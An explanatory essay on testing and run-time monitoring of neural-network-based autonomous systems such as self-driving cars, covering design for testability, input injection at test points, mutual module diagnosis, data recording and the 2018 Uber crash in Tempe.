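# Design for Testability and Run-Time Monitoring of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems

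## Why autonomous systems need instruments and monitors

An autonomous system is a machine that interprets its surroundings and chooses its own actions within a task, without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless cars, survey drones and warehouse robots. Many of these systems now perceive and decide with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training. Nobody can tell from the code how such a network will behave in a new situation. Engineers therefore design the system so that testers can read and manipulate its inner stages (design for testability), and add programs that check it against limits while it operates (run-time monitoring).

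In a self-driving car, a programmer wrote the rules that release the door locks, and anyone who reads those rules can work out when the doors will open. The software that finds pedestrians in the camera image was developed by training a network on a large collection of labelled pictures. An algorithm adjusted the network's numbers until its answers matched the labels. The pedestrian detector is a *learning-enabled component*, a part of a system whose behaviour came from training on data instead of from a programmer's written rules. Its code consists of multiplications and additions, and you can't work out from reading them whether it will recognise a person in a wheelchair at dusk.

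Suppose an autonomous car fails to slow for a cyclist. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, locate such faults in perception, reasoning or the selection of an action. The network may have labelled the cyclist as a road sign, the software may have detected the cyclist but predicted that the bicycle would turn off, or the car may have got both right and still held its speed. These faults look the same to a bystander, but each needs a different repair. Testers also have to tell a coding error from an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data. Haugh and colleagues expect diagnosis without measurements from inside the software to be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

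Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, divide the work slightly differently, into decisions about goals, the current situation and the next action. They apply the division to tasks rather than whole machines, so a mine-clearing robot might be free to choose its path and identify mines while a human decides whether to disarm them. By their definition, even a pressure-triggered landmine makes a decision about the current situation, namely whether a valid target is present. It needs no elaborate test programme, because everyone understands what sets it off. A mine that combines several kinds of sensor makes the same decision but needs far more testing, because testers understand less well what causes the decision.

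### Why a passed test may not generalise

Testers cannot try every situation a system will meet, so they have to try some and infer the rest, which requires a model of what causes the system's behaviour. For aircraft, aerodynamics predicts the limits of safe flight, so testers can fly near those limits and infer safety in between. The same theory also applies to the next aircraft. Porter and colleagues point out that no similar theory applies to decisions, since two systems doing the same job may rely on entirely different information.

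Their thought experiment is a car that has to find the edge of the road. In many places the ground rises at the edge, as with a kerb or a bank of earth. A car that developers train and test only in those places may come to rely on the rise. It would pass every test, but on a road beside a cliff it would detect no rise, and therefore no edge, and drive off. Haugh and colleagues mention an image classifier that distinguished US from Russian military equipment by the brightness of the picture, though versions of that story have circulated for decades with little documentation.

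Porter and colleagues argue that the car's behaviour did not change at the cliff, because the car processed the cliff exactly as it had processed every kerb, and that the testers were wrong about what it was detecting. They therefore advise testers to look for any behaviour they failed to predict, good or bad, since an unpredicted success undermines an inference as much as an unpredicted failure does. Bad behaviour that testers can predict is easier to manage, because operators can narrow the car's *operational domain*, the conditions in which it is approved to operate, for example by keeping it off mountain roads.

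More testing would have caught the fault only if someone had thought to vary the height of the ground separately from the position of the road edge. Many other features accompany road edges, such as gutters, parked cars and changes of texture, and a tester who does not know which of them the network uses has no particular reason to pick the right one. Hand-written rules do not automatically solve the problem either. Porter and colleagues note that someone must then judge whether the rules cover every situation, and that this becomes too difficult for people as the number of rules grows.

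### The arithmetic of testing alone

The brute-force alternative is to forget about causes and run the system until the record speaks for itself. Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need a T so long that a system failing at rate λ would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

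e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

T is about 3 billion hours for a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation for one vehicle, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Testing can support more modest claims. In an example from the University of York, a car must drive 11.6 million km without a collision to show that it averages 3.85 million km between collisions, a figure based on German crash statistics. Deaths are much rarer than collisions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles, which by the rule above requires 30 billion miles without one. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million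 autonomous miles when the paper appeared, so it would have had to drive about 1,500 times as far. It had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but the value of that evidence depends on how accurate the simulator is.

The count also starts again whenever the software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version of the software, which is awkward for developers who keep retraining their networks. One proposed workaround is to fit a trend to the failure rate as developers fix bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that such models still required excessive testing, even for conventional programs. An update to a vehicle's software can also increase the failure rate, so the trend may not be consistently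 downward.

Bayesian inference is a better way to avoid an infeasible amount of test driving. If testers already have good grounds for confidence in a vehicle, a much shorter test can confirm it, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* holds that this could bring the mileage down to a feasible level. But that prior confidence has to come mostly from knowing how the system works. The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads where the vehicle will later be used, and three billion hours on roads with kerbs would not show how it behaves near a cliff.

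### What electronics engineers did about it

Chip designers faced a similar problem decades ago. A chip with m inputs and n storage elements has 2^(m+n) possible combinations of input and stored state. Lam (1982), in *LSI/VLSI Design for Testability Analysis and General Approach*, found that exhaustively testing a chip with 40 inputs and 140 storage elements would take about 3 × 10^39 years at ten million patterns a second.

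The industry's answer was *design for testability*, which means deliberately designing a product so that testers can later examine it thoroughly, at low cost, and trust the result. Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, explain it with the example of a wire deep inside a circuit that may be stuck at 0. A test must drive the wire towards 1, because otherwise the fault has no effect, and then carry the resulting error to an output where the tester can see it. *Controllability* is the extent to which testers can put a chosen part of a system into a chosen state or feed it a chosen input. *Observability* is the extent to which they can determine a system's internal state from signals they can read. Abraham (2020), in *Design for Testability*, still teaches both concepts to chip designers.

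Engineers quantified both controllability and observability. The program TMEAS gave every line in a circuit a controllability score between 0 and 1, which started at 1 at the chip's inputs and fell as signals passed through components. Observability fell in the opposite direction, from the outputs inwards. For example, a NAND gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1. For a NAND gate with n inputs, TMEAS's formula multiplies controllability by 1/2^(n−1), which is one half for two inputs and 1/512 for ten. Scores near zero showed designers where to add a test point, an extra connection for reading or setting an internal signal.

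A more thorough method, scan-in/scan-out, links the chip's storage elements into one long chain during testing. Testers can then load any internal state and read the result back, bit by bit, through one or two extra pins. Testing this way is slow, and the method does not suit memory chips with thousands of storage elements. It makes it practical to aim tests at particular faults, but it does not make exhaustive testing possible.

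Much of this applies to a self-driving car if its designers have divided the software into stages. They can let testers read the list of objects that perception passes to planning and insert a false list at the same point. Testers can also feed the edge detector an artificial scene with a clear road edge on flat ground and check its output before the car moves. If someone thought to run it, that experiment would expose the cliff problem without risking a car.

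The analogy with chips fails inside a neural network. An engineer can calculate the correct value for a wire in a chip from the design, but a number in the middle of a trained network has no such specification. The network is perfectly observable in one sense, because developers can print every number in it. However, Haugh and colleagues note that many tricky steps separate a list of the weights in layer 17 from the finding that a system recognises cats by their ears and colouring.

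The other gap is the lack of a complete list of possible faults. Lam made a finite and realistic list a prerequisite of design for testability, with faults such as lines stuck at 0 or 1, neighbouring conductors that short together, and broken wires. With such a list, an engineer can report what percentage of the faults a test detects. The car at the cliff has no broken part, and its hardware computes exactly what training produced. Nobody has a list of all the wrong things a network might have learned, so engineers cannot calculate what percentage of them a test detects.

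Haugh and colleagues use the term *cognitive instrumentation* for measuring the internal states of the software that perceives, reasons and chooses actions, and they compare it to reading temperature or torque inside an engine. A complete record of these states is too complicated for anyone to understand, and a few arbitrary readings explain too little, so researchers have to find a small set that is enough to explain the software's behavior. Software that reports its own reasons still needs instrumentation, because somebody has to check those reports against what actually happened inside.

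### Monitoring, verification and assurance

Instruments make tests more informative, but some situations remain untested, so there is also interest in checking the system during use. Writers use "run-time monitoring", "run-time verification" and "run-time assurance" interchangeably, but Brat and Pai (2023) distinguish between them in the NASA memorandum *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*.

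Monitoring is the observation of a running system, its functions, its inputs or its environment. A *run-time monitor* is a program that does this and reports when a stated condition fails. Verification is monitoring that formally checks the observed data against a specification while the system runs, though Brat and Pai mostly use "monitoring" and "verification" as synonyms. *Run-time assurance* adds a response that the monitor triggers, such as an alarm, a shutdown or a switch from the capable but less trusted *primary controller* to a simpler, better verified *backup controller*. For example, a program that logs each time a car follows too closely is a monitor, and connecting it to the brakes would make the system an example of run-time assurance.

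Aviation has used such arrangements for years. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on some military aircraft detects an imminent impact with the ground and alerts the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control and steers the aircraft onto a safe path. Another scheme compares redundant satellite measurements to detect a faulty GPS signal. These precedents are encouraging, but they concern physical quantities, and "too close to the ground" is fairly easy to define.

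Brat and Pai want the whole assurance scheme to be simpler than the system it protects, and at least as well assured. They add that developers must still assure the system itself. Simplicity is easy to achieve in an altitude monitor but much harder in one that has to judge whether a car has misread the scene in front of it, since that may be nearly as hard as reading the scene correctly.

### How defence testing joined the two

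The US military had reason to want such monitors anyway. According to *Autonomous Systems*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the department's test office held its first workshop on the problems of testing autonomous systems in 2015 and held more in 2019 and 2022. An August 2018 Pentagon roadmap proposed shifting much of the burden of analysis and testing onto a simpler mechanism that would constrain the system as it ran.

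Haugh and colleagues, writing the following month for a meeting of American and British officials, accepted the idea and extended it, arguing that monitors must cover the system's decisions as well as its physical limits. In the cyclist example, a monitor of physical limits reacts when the gap becomes too small. A monitor of decisions could react earlier, when the cyclist vanishes from the car's list of objects between one camera frame and the next. It needs access to that list, which it can get from the instruments that testers use to diagnose faults, so design for testability also helps with run-time monitoring.

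The paper acknowledges that any behaviour that design and training could not assure would need a monitor with a response ready, and that bad decisions are harder to detect than bad movements. An enemy might trigger the fail-safe response on purpose, and the fail-safe would itself need to be verified. The paper surveys problems and research directions, and it reports no trial of the combination.

Seven years later the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommended both practices. It describes run-time assurance as a deterministic wrapper around the software under test, with authority to intervene, and values it partly because it lets testers try riskier scenarios. It also warns that run-time assurance adds computing load, and that a safety boundary in many dimensions is hard to define and to check in real time. Cognitive instrumentation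 requires specialised engineering and produces more data than testers can easily digest, and the readings may still fail to make an AI component understandable.

Run-time assurance is more mature than cognitive instrumentation. For run-time assurance, the Department of Defense could direct its testers to an existing monitoring tool, R2U2, and a 2015 paper on safe testing. It still called cognitive instrumentation an emerging solution, acknowledged that resources for it were lacking, and referred readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI.

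## Dividing the system so that each stage can be tested

Testers can read or replace an intermediate result only if the software produces one. Much of what they can learn therefore depends on choices developers make long before testing starts. Porter and colleagues describe two such choices.

One design choice is whether to make the system modular or monolithic. In a *modular* system, the output of one process becomes the input of another. A *monolithic* system takes in all its inputs together and produces all its outputs together, as when one large network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. The other choice is whether the information inside the system is symbolic or sub-symbolic. Information is *symbolic* if a person can read it, like "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, walking left", and *sub-symbolic* if it is a pattern of numbers with no obvious meaning. Both distinctions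 are matters of degree, and monolithic systems tend to be sub-symbolic.

To locate a fault, testers need both modularity and symbolic content, so that they can trace where information goes and read what it is. If a chain of networks passed along unreadable numbers, testers could record every number and still not know which network produced the first wrong one.

Porter and colleagues recommend that the US military consider adopting common, modular architectures because these make testing easier. They leave the detailed design to developers but describe a useful compromise in which neural networks pass readable results to one another. Their toy example is a system that recognises manufactured objects from any angle. One network turns pixel colours into edges, the next joins the edges into corners, and later ones build shapes, group the shapes into an object and recognise it. Nobody can read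 the inside of these networks, but testers know what each should receive and produce. They could give the corner-finding network the nine visible edges of a cube and check that it finds seven corners.

Modules that pass their own tests may still fail when combined. If the edge-finder misses 2% of edges independently, it will find all nine edges of a cube only 0.98⁹ ≈ 83% of the time, so about one cube in six reaches the next stage with at least one edge missing. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend testing modules singly and then in longer and longer chains, building forwards from the first module and backwards from the last.

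### Obtaining and checking a model of the decisions

All this is meant to produce a *decision model*, the testers' account of what information causes the system to act as it does. The car at the cliff passed its tests because the testers' decision model was wrong. Porter and colleagues describe a procedure for obtaining, verifying, validating and accrediting such a model.

Testers can obtain the model of a modular, symbolic system largely by reading its design. For a monolithic network, they have to infer it by varying the inputs and watching the outputs, which takes a great many realistic inputs. Recorded data are fine for testing a classifier that only labels pictures, but much less useful for a drone that can fly around an ambiguous object to get a better view, because the recording contains only the views from the original flight.

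In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) also argue that replaying recorded data can show that software runs on the flight computer, but not how its decisions alter the spacecraft's motion. They instead connect the flight processor to a simulator, which sends an observation in the format of real telemetry, receives an action from the controller, and calculates what happens next. They used this kind of test on a neural network that controls a spacecraft's orientation, then tested the network in orbit.

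Simulation is circular as a way to test the network, because the simulator must reproduce the features the network relies on, and testers don't know what those are until they have a decision model. Porter and colleagues see no fully satisfactory solution. They suggest using simulation to get permission for limited live tests, then using the live results to correct both the simulator and the model.

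The next step is an inexpensive review to catch decision models that are obviously bad. For example, if a car finds the edge of the road from painted lines, developers can tell without a test programme that it will fail on gravel. They can then redesign the model before spending money on verification.

Testers verify a model that passes this review by deriving predictions from it and comparing them with what the system does. They validate it by repeating the comparison in realistic conditions. Accreditation is the decision to accept the model for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because a tester filling gaps between test results needs a different model from a soldier deciding whether to send the robot out today.

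The most valuable tests are those that could prove the model wrong. For the car at the cliff, a road edge on flat ground would have been such a test. Porter and colleagues value unpredicted behaviour, good or bad, for the same reason. But testers have to diagnose that behaviour before counting it against the decision model, because a broken sensor or actuator can cause it even when the model is right. If the hardware worked, they have to find out whether the system used the right information wrongly or used different information.

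Suppose a car brakes late for pedestrians on overcast days. It may be misjudging their distance in flat light, in which case testers can keep distance as a variable in their model of the car's behavior and correct how it relates to braking. Or the car may be responding to the shadows at the pedestrians' feet instead. In that case, every earlier inference that assumed the car was using distance is suspect, including those from tests it passed.

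The procedure is sensible, but it is a roadmap, and Porter and colleagues report no trial of it from start to finish. It also does not specify how much checking is enough. They suggest estimating, for each test condition, the probability that simulated results match reality acceptably, which would at least show where the evidence is weak.

### Replacing a stage's output with the truth

Software can also have test points between stages. Overwriting the data at these points, called *input injection*, is the most direct way to find which stage caused an error.

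A simulated car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian who is crossing the road. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second, so it needs 15²/(2 × 6) ≈ 19 m to stop. The designers meant it to start braking 30 m away, but it starts one second late, at 15 m, and reaches the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 15) ≈ 6.7 m/s.

The car's software detects objects, predicts their paths, plans a response and commands the brakes. Because the simulator holds the true position of everything in the scene, testers can rerun the approach and replace one stage's output at a time. First they replace the detector's list of objects with the true list. If the car now brakes at 30 m, the fault is in the sensors or the detector. If it still brakes late, they restore the detector's list and replace the predicted path with the pedestrian's actual path. If the car then brakes on time, the fault is in prediction.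 If the car brakes late even when testers inject the correct brake command, they should check the brakes.

They can also narrow the search within a stage, for example by correcting the pedestrian's speed in the object list but not her position.

When testers replace the detector's output with a true object list that arrives instantly, they remove both the detector's mistakes and its processing time. A correct but slow detector then looks the same as an inaccurate one. Testers can distinguish the two by repeating the test with the true list delayed by the detector's normal processing time.

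A fault in one stage can also be missed when two stages are faulty. Suppose the detector and the planner each add half a second of delay. With a true object list, the car starts braking at 22.5 m and stops with nearly 4 m to spare. A tester who checks only for collisions would pass the planner, and would need to measure where braking begins to find its delay.

Errors in two stages can also cancel, so that correcting only one makes the system worse. If the detector always places people 3 m too close, developers may have tuned the planner to compensate, and the car will then brake too late when the planner receives the true positions.

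A correct list may also lack something that the planner needs. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an incorrect internal picture of the world from an incomplete one, with braking on ice as the example. A car might record its wheels' grip accurately and still brake badly because it has no data on temperature or recent weather. Injecting true values into the existing fields would not fix this, and testers might wrongly blame the planner.

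Sparrow and colleagues also discuss the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. They wrote before investigators had finished, so they could only suggest possible causes. The software might have mistaken her for a harmless object such as a plastic bag, misjudged where she was relative to the road, or predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. Testers could use injection to distinguish between these errors.

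Their remaining possibility was that the software had identified the hazard correctly, but the designers had left the response to the human driver because the system raised too many false alarms. In that case no stage malfunctioned, so supplying a true object list would not change the outcome. The remedy would be to divide the work differently between car and driver.

Test points are also useful on a real track. Porter and colleagues suggest relabelling what perception reports, so that the rest of the system treats a mannequin as a living person or a shipping container as a tank. Testers then do not need a real person or tank, but the trial tests only the stages after the relabelling, since the system never has to recognise either one. An attacker could also inject data through the channel that testers use. Porter and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would weigh it case by case.

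### Isolating code, and getting access to it

*Code isolation* separates critical software, such as flight control, from everything else, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the others. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends it partly because it reduces testing. Developers can run a short test after changing noncritical code and reserve the exhaustive test for changes to critical modules. This eases the problem of evidence becoming outdated with every software update, but isolating the code takes time and money and requires an architecture that is already modular.

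Isolation is less helpful with learned components. It can keep a crash in the entertainment program from disabling the brakes, but a detector can still send a wrong object list through the proper interface. If developers retrain the detector, the planner's code stays the same, but the planner has been tested only on lists from the old detector. The guidebook warns that modular designs can hide such dependencies between components and make the resulting failures hard to diagnose. When developers retrain a stage, testers should therefore repeat the chain tests from that stage onwards, however well isolated the code is.

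None of this helps if the developer denies testers access to the system's internals. Porter and colleagues say that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. To protect their algorithms, the programmes also refused to let anyone instrument the systems, so testers could not infer the decision model from data either. The people certifying a system therefore had to treat it as a black box, even though its developer could read it.

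They recommend that the department acquire rights to the decision software and the data it generates. They admit that this is against developers' interests and that the department has historically failed to get such rights. Five years later, the guidebook still noted that independent testers cannot access or copy some vendors' data, and that some vendors invent their own data labels without explaining them clearly.

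The guidebook proposes a partial remedy: an open architecture with government-owned interfaces and built-in connections for test instruments. Testers could then read and inject object lists without seeing the source code, though they would still need it to obtain a decision model from the design. The guidebook also acknowledges that standard interfaces may rule out some unusual or efficient designs, and that an adversary who learns the architecture could exploit it.

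### When modules check one another

In a simulator, testers know the ground truth and can inject it. A car on the road has no such reference, but its modules often overlap enough to be checked against one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives the example of a car working out where it is. Satellite positioning and map-matching both estimate its position, while lidar (laser ranging), cameras and inertial sensors each estimate how far it has just moved. When the estimates conflict, something is wrong, but the conflict alone may not show which module is at fault or whether more than one is.

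*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966), a computer engineering paper, provides a theory for finding the faulty units in a system of n units that test one another. Each test result is 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail. A healthy unit always reports the correct result, but a faulty one may report either. The complete set of results is the *syndrome*. A system is *t-diagnosable* if the syndrome identifies every faulty unit whenever at most t units are faulty.

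They proved that this requires at least 2t + 1 units. Suppose there are only 2t, and half of them are faulty. Each half might pass all its own members and fail everyone in the other half. The syndrome would be the same if the healthy and faulty halves changed places, so nobody could tell which half was faulty.

They also proved that at least t other units must test each unit. If fewer than t units test unit A, all of A's testers could be faulty, which leaves no reliable result about A. The syndrome might then fit both the case where only the testers are faulty and the case where A is faulty too, since neither case exceeds t faults.

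Those requirements are necessary but not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that they suffice if no two units test each other, and they also solved the general case. In the form that Antonante and colleagues give, let Γ(X) be the set of units outside a group X that at least one member of X tests. The system is t-diagnosable if and only if:

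- n ≥ 2t + 1
- at least t units test each unit
- for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, every group X of n − 2t + p units satisfies |Γ(X)| > p

The condition on Γ(X) excludes groups that test too few of the other modules. In a system of five modules, A, B and C all test one another, D and E test each other, and A also tests D and E. Each module is tested by two others, so the simpler requirements hold for t = 2. Suppose that A and C fail each other and both fail B, while every other test passes, including B's tests of A and C. B must be faulty, because if it were healthy, A and C would both be healthy too, and healthy modules would not fail each other. Either A or C must also be faulty, but only tests by D or E could show which, and D and E test neither. In the formula, p = 1 and X = {D, E}, which tests nothing outside itself, so |Γ(X)| = 0.

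#### Five modules and two faults

In a ring of five modules, module 1 tests module 2, module 2 tests module 3, and so on until module 5 tests module 1. If only the test of module 1 fails, and at most two modules are faulty, then module 5 must be healthy. If it were faulty, module 4 would also be faulty for passing it, and so would module 3 for passing module 4, making three faults. Module 1 is therefore faulty, and its pass for module 2 is unreliable. The test results would be the same if module 2 were also faulty, because its pass for module 3 would be unreliable too, so the ring can identify one fault but not two.

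Preparata and colleagues call a system *sequentially* diagnosable if the test results always identify at least one faulty unit, which engineers can replace before testing again. This might be good enough in a workshop, but a moving car cannot stop to replace a faulty module, though it can ignore it.

The remedy is for each module to test the next two, which takes ten tests instead of five. Each module then has two testers, and no two modules test each other. Suppose modules 1 and 2 are faulty:

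| Module doing the testing | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | Anything for 2 and 3 |
| 2 (faulty) | Anything for 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Passes 4 and 5 |
| 4 | Passes 5, fails 1 |
| 5 | Fails 1 and 2 |

If module 5 were faulty, modules 3 and 4 would also have to be faulty, since both passed it. That would again make three faults, one more than the limit. Module 5 is therefore healthy, so its test results are correct and modules 1 and 2 are faulty. Since at most two modules can be faulty, modules 3 and 4 are healthy.

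The guarantee no longer holds if a third module is faulty, and the diagnosis gives no sign that it is wrong. Suppose modules 1, 2 and 3 are all faulty, pass one another and fail modules 4 and 5. The same reasoning, still assuming at most two faults, leads the car to classify 4 and 5 as faulty and discard its only healthy modules. Three simultaneous faults would be rare if faults were independent, but fog can degrade several sensors at once. Such a *common-cause failure* can easily cause more than t faults, whatever t the designers chose.

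#### From processors to perception

Real perception systems also differ from those in the original work, which concerned processors that all perform the same computation. Perception modules produce different kinds of output at different rates. A pedestrian detector cannot check a position estimate from satellite navigation, so even a car with many modules may have few that can usefully test any particular one.

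*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends the method to mixed modules like these. It represents modules, outputs and tests as a graph, and treats every module as a black box. Some of its algorithms look for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. Others calculate probabilities, or train a neural network on the graph to predict the faults. Choosing the smallest set is reasonable but can be wrong. In the ring above, it would pick module 1 alone even when module 2 was also faulty.

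The researchers tested the algorithms on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a driving simulator. Some of the algorithms were more accurate than common baselines, and they gave enough warning to stop the car before a crash in realistic scenarios. They usually ran in under five milliseconds. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had recreated the failures in simulation, so the tests provide little evidence of how often too many faults would occur at once on real roads.

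Another weakness is the assumption that a healthy module always tests correctly, since two healthy sensors can disagree because of ordinary noise. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) mentions later work that drops this assumption. For robots, *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) applies a set of reliability tests to intermediate outputs and uses a causal model of how the test results depend on faults, the robot's state and its surroundings. Designers still have to choose suitable tests for each application.

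### The case for an undivided network

Readable interfaces discard information. An object list might give a pedestrian's position and speed but omit that she is looking at her phone. A single network trained from camera to controls, often called *end-to-end*, can keep any information in the image that helps it brake at the right moment, and training adjusts all its parts towards that result. In 2020, Porter and colleagues accepted that fully symbolic systems are hard to optimise and typically perform worse, and they expected testers to see few of them. This was a general judgement about AI built for specific tasks, so it doesn't establish how much a readable object list would reduce driving performance today.

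If an end-to-end car brakes late, the obvious places for testers to intervene are the camera images and the controls. They can render a thousand artificial pedestrians and learn which ones cause late braking, but they can't give the planner a true object list, because there is no separate planner. The rendered images also have to be realistic enough that the network responds as it would to a real camera, whereas an object list is only a few lines of data.

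Replacing parts may be harder too. Porter and colleagues note that a network closely tuned to one sensor may perform better until someone replaces the sensor. They advise testers to measure the time, data and computing power the network needs to regain its old performance. A buyer who compared only driving scores would overlook these requirements.

Developers can use different approaches in different parts of the machine. The spacecraft architecture that Hobbs and colleagues describe passes tasks, routes, waypoints and control commands between layers, so one layer can be a learned controller while the commands going into and out of it remain readable. The networks for this sort of control are usually small, with two to six hidden layers. A car could be divided in the same way, with a learned detector that passes a list of objects to a learned planner.

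Another compromise is to train an end-to-end network to output its controls along with something people can read, such as a map of the objects around the car or a written explanation. This helps more if the network computes its controls from the map alone, because a wrong map then leads to wrong driving, and testers can inject a corrected one. If the map comes from a side branch of the network, the car may brake properly for a pedestrian who is missing from the map, or fail to brake for one the map shows clearly.

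Where the map feeds into the controls, or the developers claim it does, testers can check the connection by input injection. They delete the pedestrian from the map but leave her in the camera image. If the braking doesn't change, the map had no detectable effect on that decision. A change is harder to interpret, because training probably never included a map that contradicted the image, and the contradiction itself may have caused the change.

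A smaller edit is more informative. If testers move the pedestrian 5 m further away on the map, a car that relies on the map should start braking about 5 m later. If the braking point moves by only 1 m, most of the information about the pedestrian's position probably reaches the controls by another route.

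## Recording what the system perceived and decided

Testers can replace one stage's output with ground truth only if they can recreate the situation that went wrong, so they need a record of it. Porter and colleagues say the record must include at least the inputs the system received and the behaviour it produced. They prefer to include intermediate results too, such as object lists and predicted paths, because inferring a decision model from inputs and outputs alone takes a lot of data.

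Human observers can't supply this record. Writing down the conditions and the system's response at every test point would overwhelm the test staff, and hiring more observers would not help much. An observer might note "pedestrian crossing at dusk, car braked late" for one run and "pedestrian crossing at dusk, car braked on time" for the next. The two situations look the same to the observer, but the camera images differ in thousands of pixel values, any of which may have affected the network. As a result, a system that always responds identically to identical input looks random in the notes. Observers also can't see the list of objects the system detected.

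The system therefore has to record what it perceives and decides. Porter and colleagues propose a *built-in infrastructure for recording data*, or BIRD. Its on-board part, cognitive instrumentation, copies chosen signals from the software into storage. The rest transmits the recordings securely, combines those from different vehicles and trials, and stores them where testers and developers can use them. They want the military to formally require all this from the start, because software programmes that left it until late had ended up with a mess. Testers could then also use data from exercises and real missions, which they otherwise rarely see.

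Engineers must be able to change which signals the system records. Early in testing, nobody knows which variables matter, so engineers may have to record nearly everything. As they learn more, they can record fewer signals, perhaps only a core set some time after the system enters service, but an accident or a software update may give them reason to record others.

### What to record

For a car whose software detects objects, predicts their paths and plans a response, a useful log contains at least the following:

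| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Whether any sensor picked up the pedestrian |
| Tracked objects, with class and confidence | Whether perception found her, and what it took her for |
| Predicted paths | Where the software expected her to go |
| Chosen and rejected plans | Whether the planner considered braking |
| Monitor verdicts | Whether a check failed, and what happened next |
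| Software version, including network weights, settings and map | Which program made the decision |
| Synchronised time | The order of events |

Rejected plans are easy to leave out of the log because the software discards them within milliseconds. But if a car holds its speed towards a pedestrian, the planner may never have generated a plan to brake, or it may have generated one and rejected it because it scored poorly on passenger comfort. Engineers would repair these two faults differently, and they can't tell which one occurred from the chosen plan alone.

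Engineers should synchronise the sensors' clocks and stamp each measurement when the sensor takes it, because the delay before it reaches the computer varies. At 20 m/s, a 50-millisecond disagreement between the camera's clock and the lidar's shifts the car's apparent position by a metre. Clock errors can also make a brake command seem to come before the detection that prompted it.

### The data budget

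Recording everything is expensive, mainly because of the cameras. Eight cameras with 1920 × 1080 pixels, running at 30 frames a second and 1.5 bytes a pixel, produce

8 × 1920 × 1080 × 1.5 × 30 ≈ 746 megabytes a second, or 2.7 terabytes an hour.

Recording a list of 200 objects, at 100 bytes each, ten times a second produces 0.2 megabytes a second, or 0.72 gigabytes an hour, which is about 3,700 times less than the video. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, an hour of object lists would upload in about a minute, and an hour of video in about 60 hours.

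Compression shrinks video considerably. The usual methods discard detail that people don't notice but that a neural network may use, so compressed video is fine for a human investigator but less reliable for rerunning the software.

The usual compromise is to record object lists continuously and keep raw sensor data only around certain events. For example, the recorder might hold the last 30 seconds of video in a fixed block of about 22 gigabytes, overwriting the oldest part as new video arrives. When a trigger occurs, such as hard braking, a collision or a human taking over, the recorder saves the contents and continues recording for a set time.

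Triggered recording loses anything that developed before the saved period and any event for which nobody defined a trigger. For example, if a car never detects a child and passes within 20 cm of him without braking, no trigger fires, the video is overwritten, and the object list does not include the child. Triggered recording is therefore weakest at capturing failures that the system did not notice. Also saving some randomly chosen stretches of driving would catch a few of these failures and give testers ordinary driving for comparison.

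### Tempe, March 2018

Sparrow and colleagues could only list possible causes when they discussed the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, later had the car's recordings. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, as a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's driving software approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with a human operator on board.

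| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
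| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and previous positions, but it discarded those positions each time the class changed. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It also had no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. The car therefore detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of it.

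Once the software recognised the emergency, it withheld braking for one second, as its designers intended. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, and wanted to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Avoiding the woman would then have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the software was not meant to brake fully just to soften an impact. The software had predicted the wrong path and its designers had relied on the operator to handle the emergency, so two of the possibilities that Sparrow and colleagues had raised were true.

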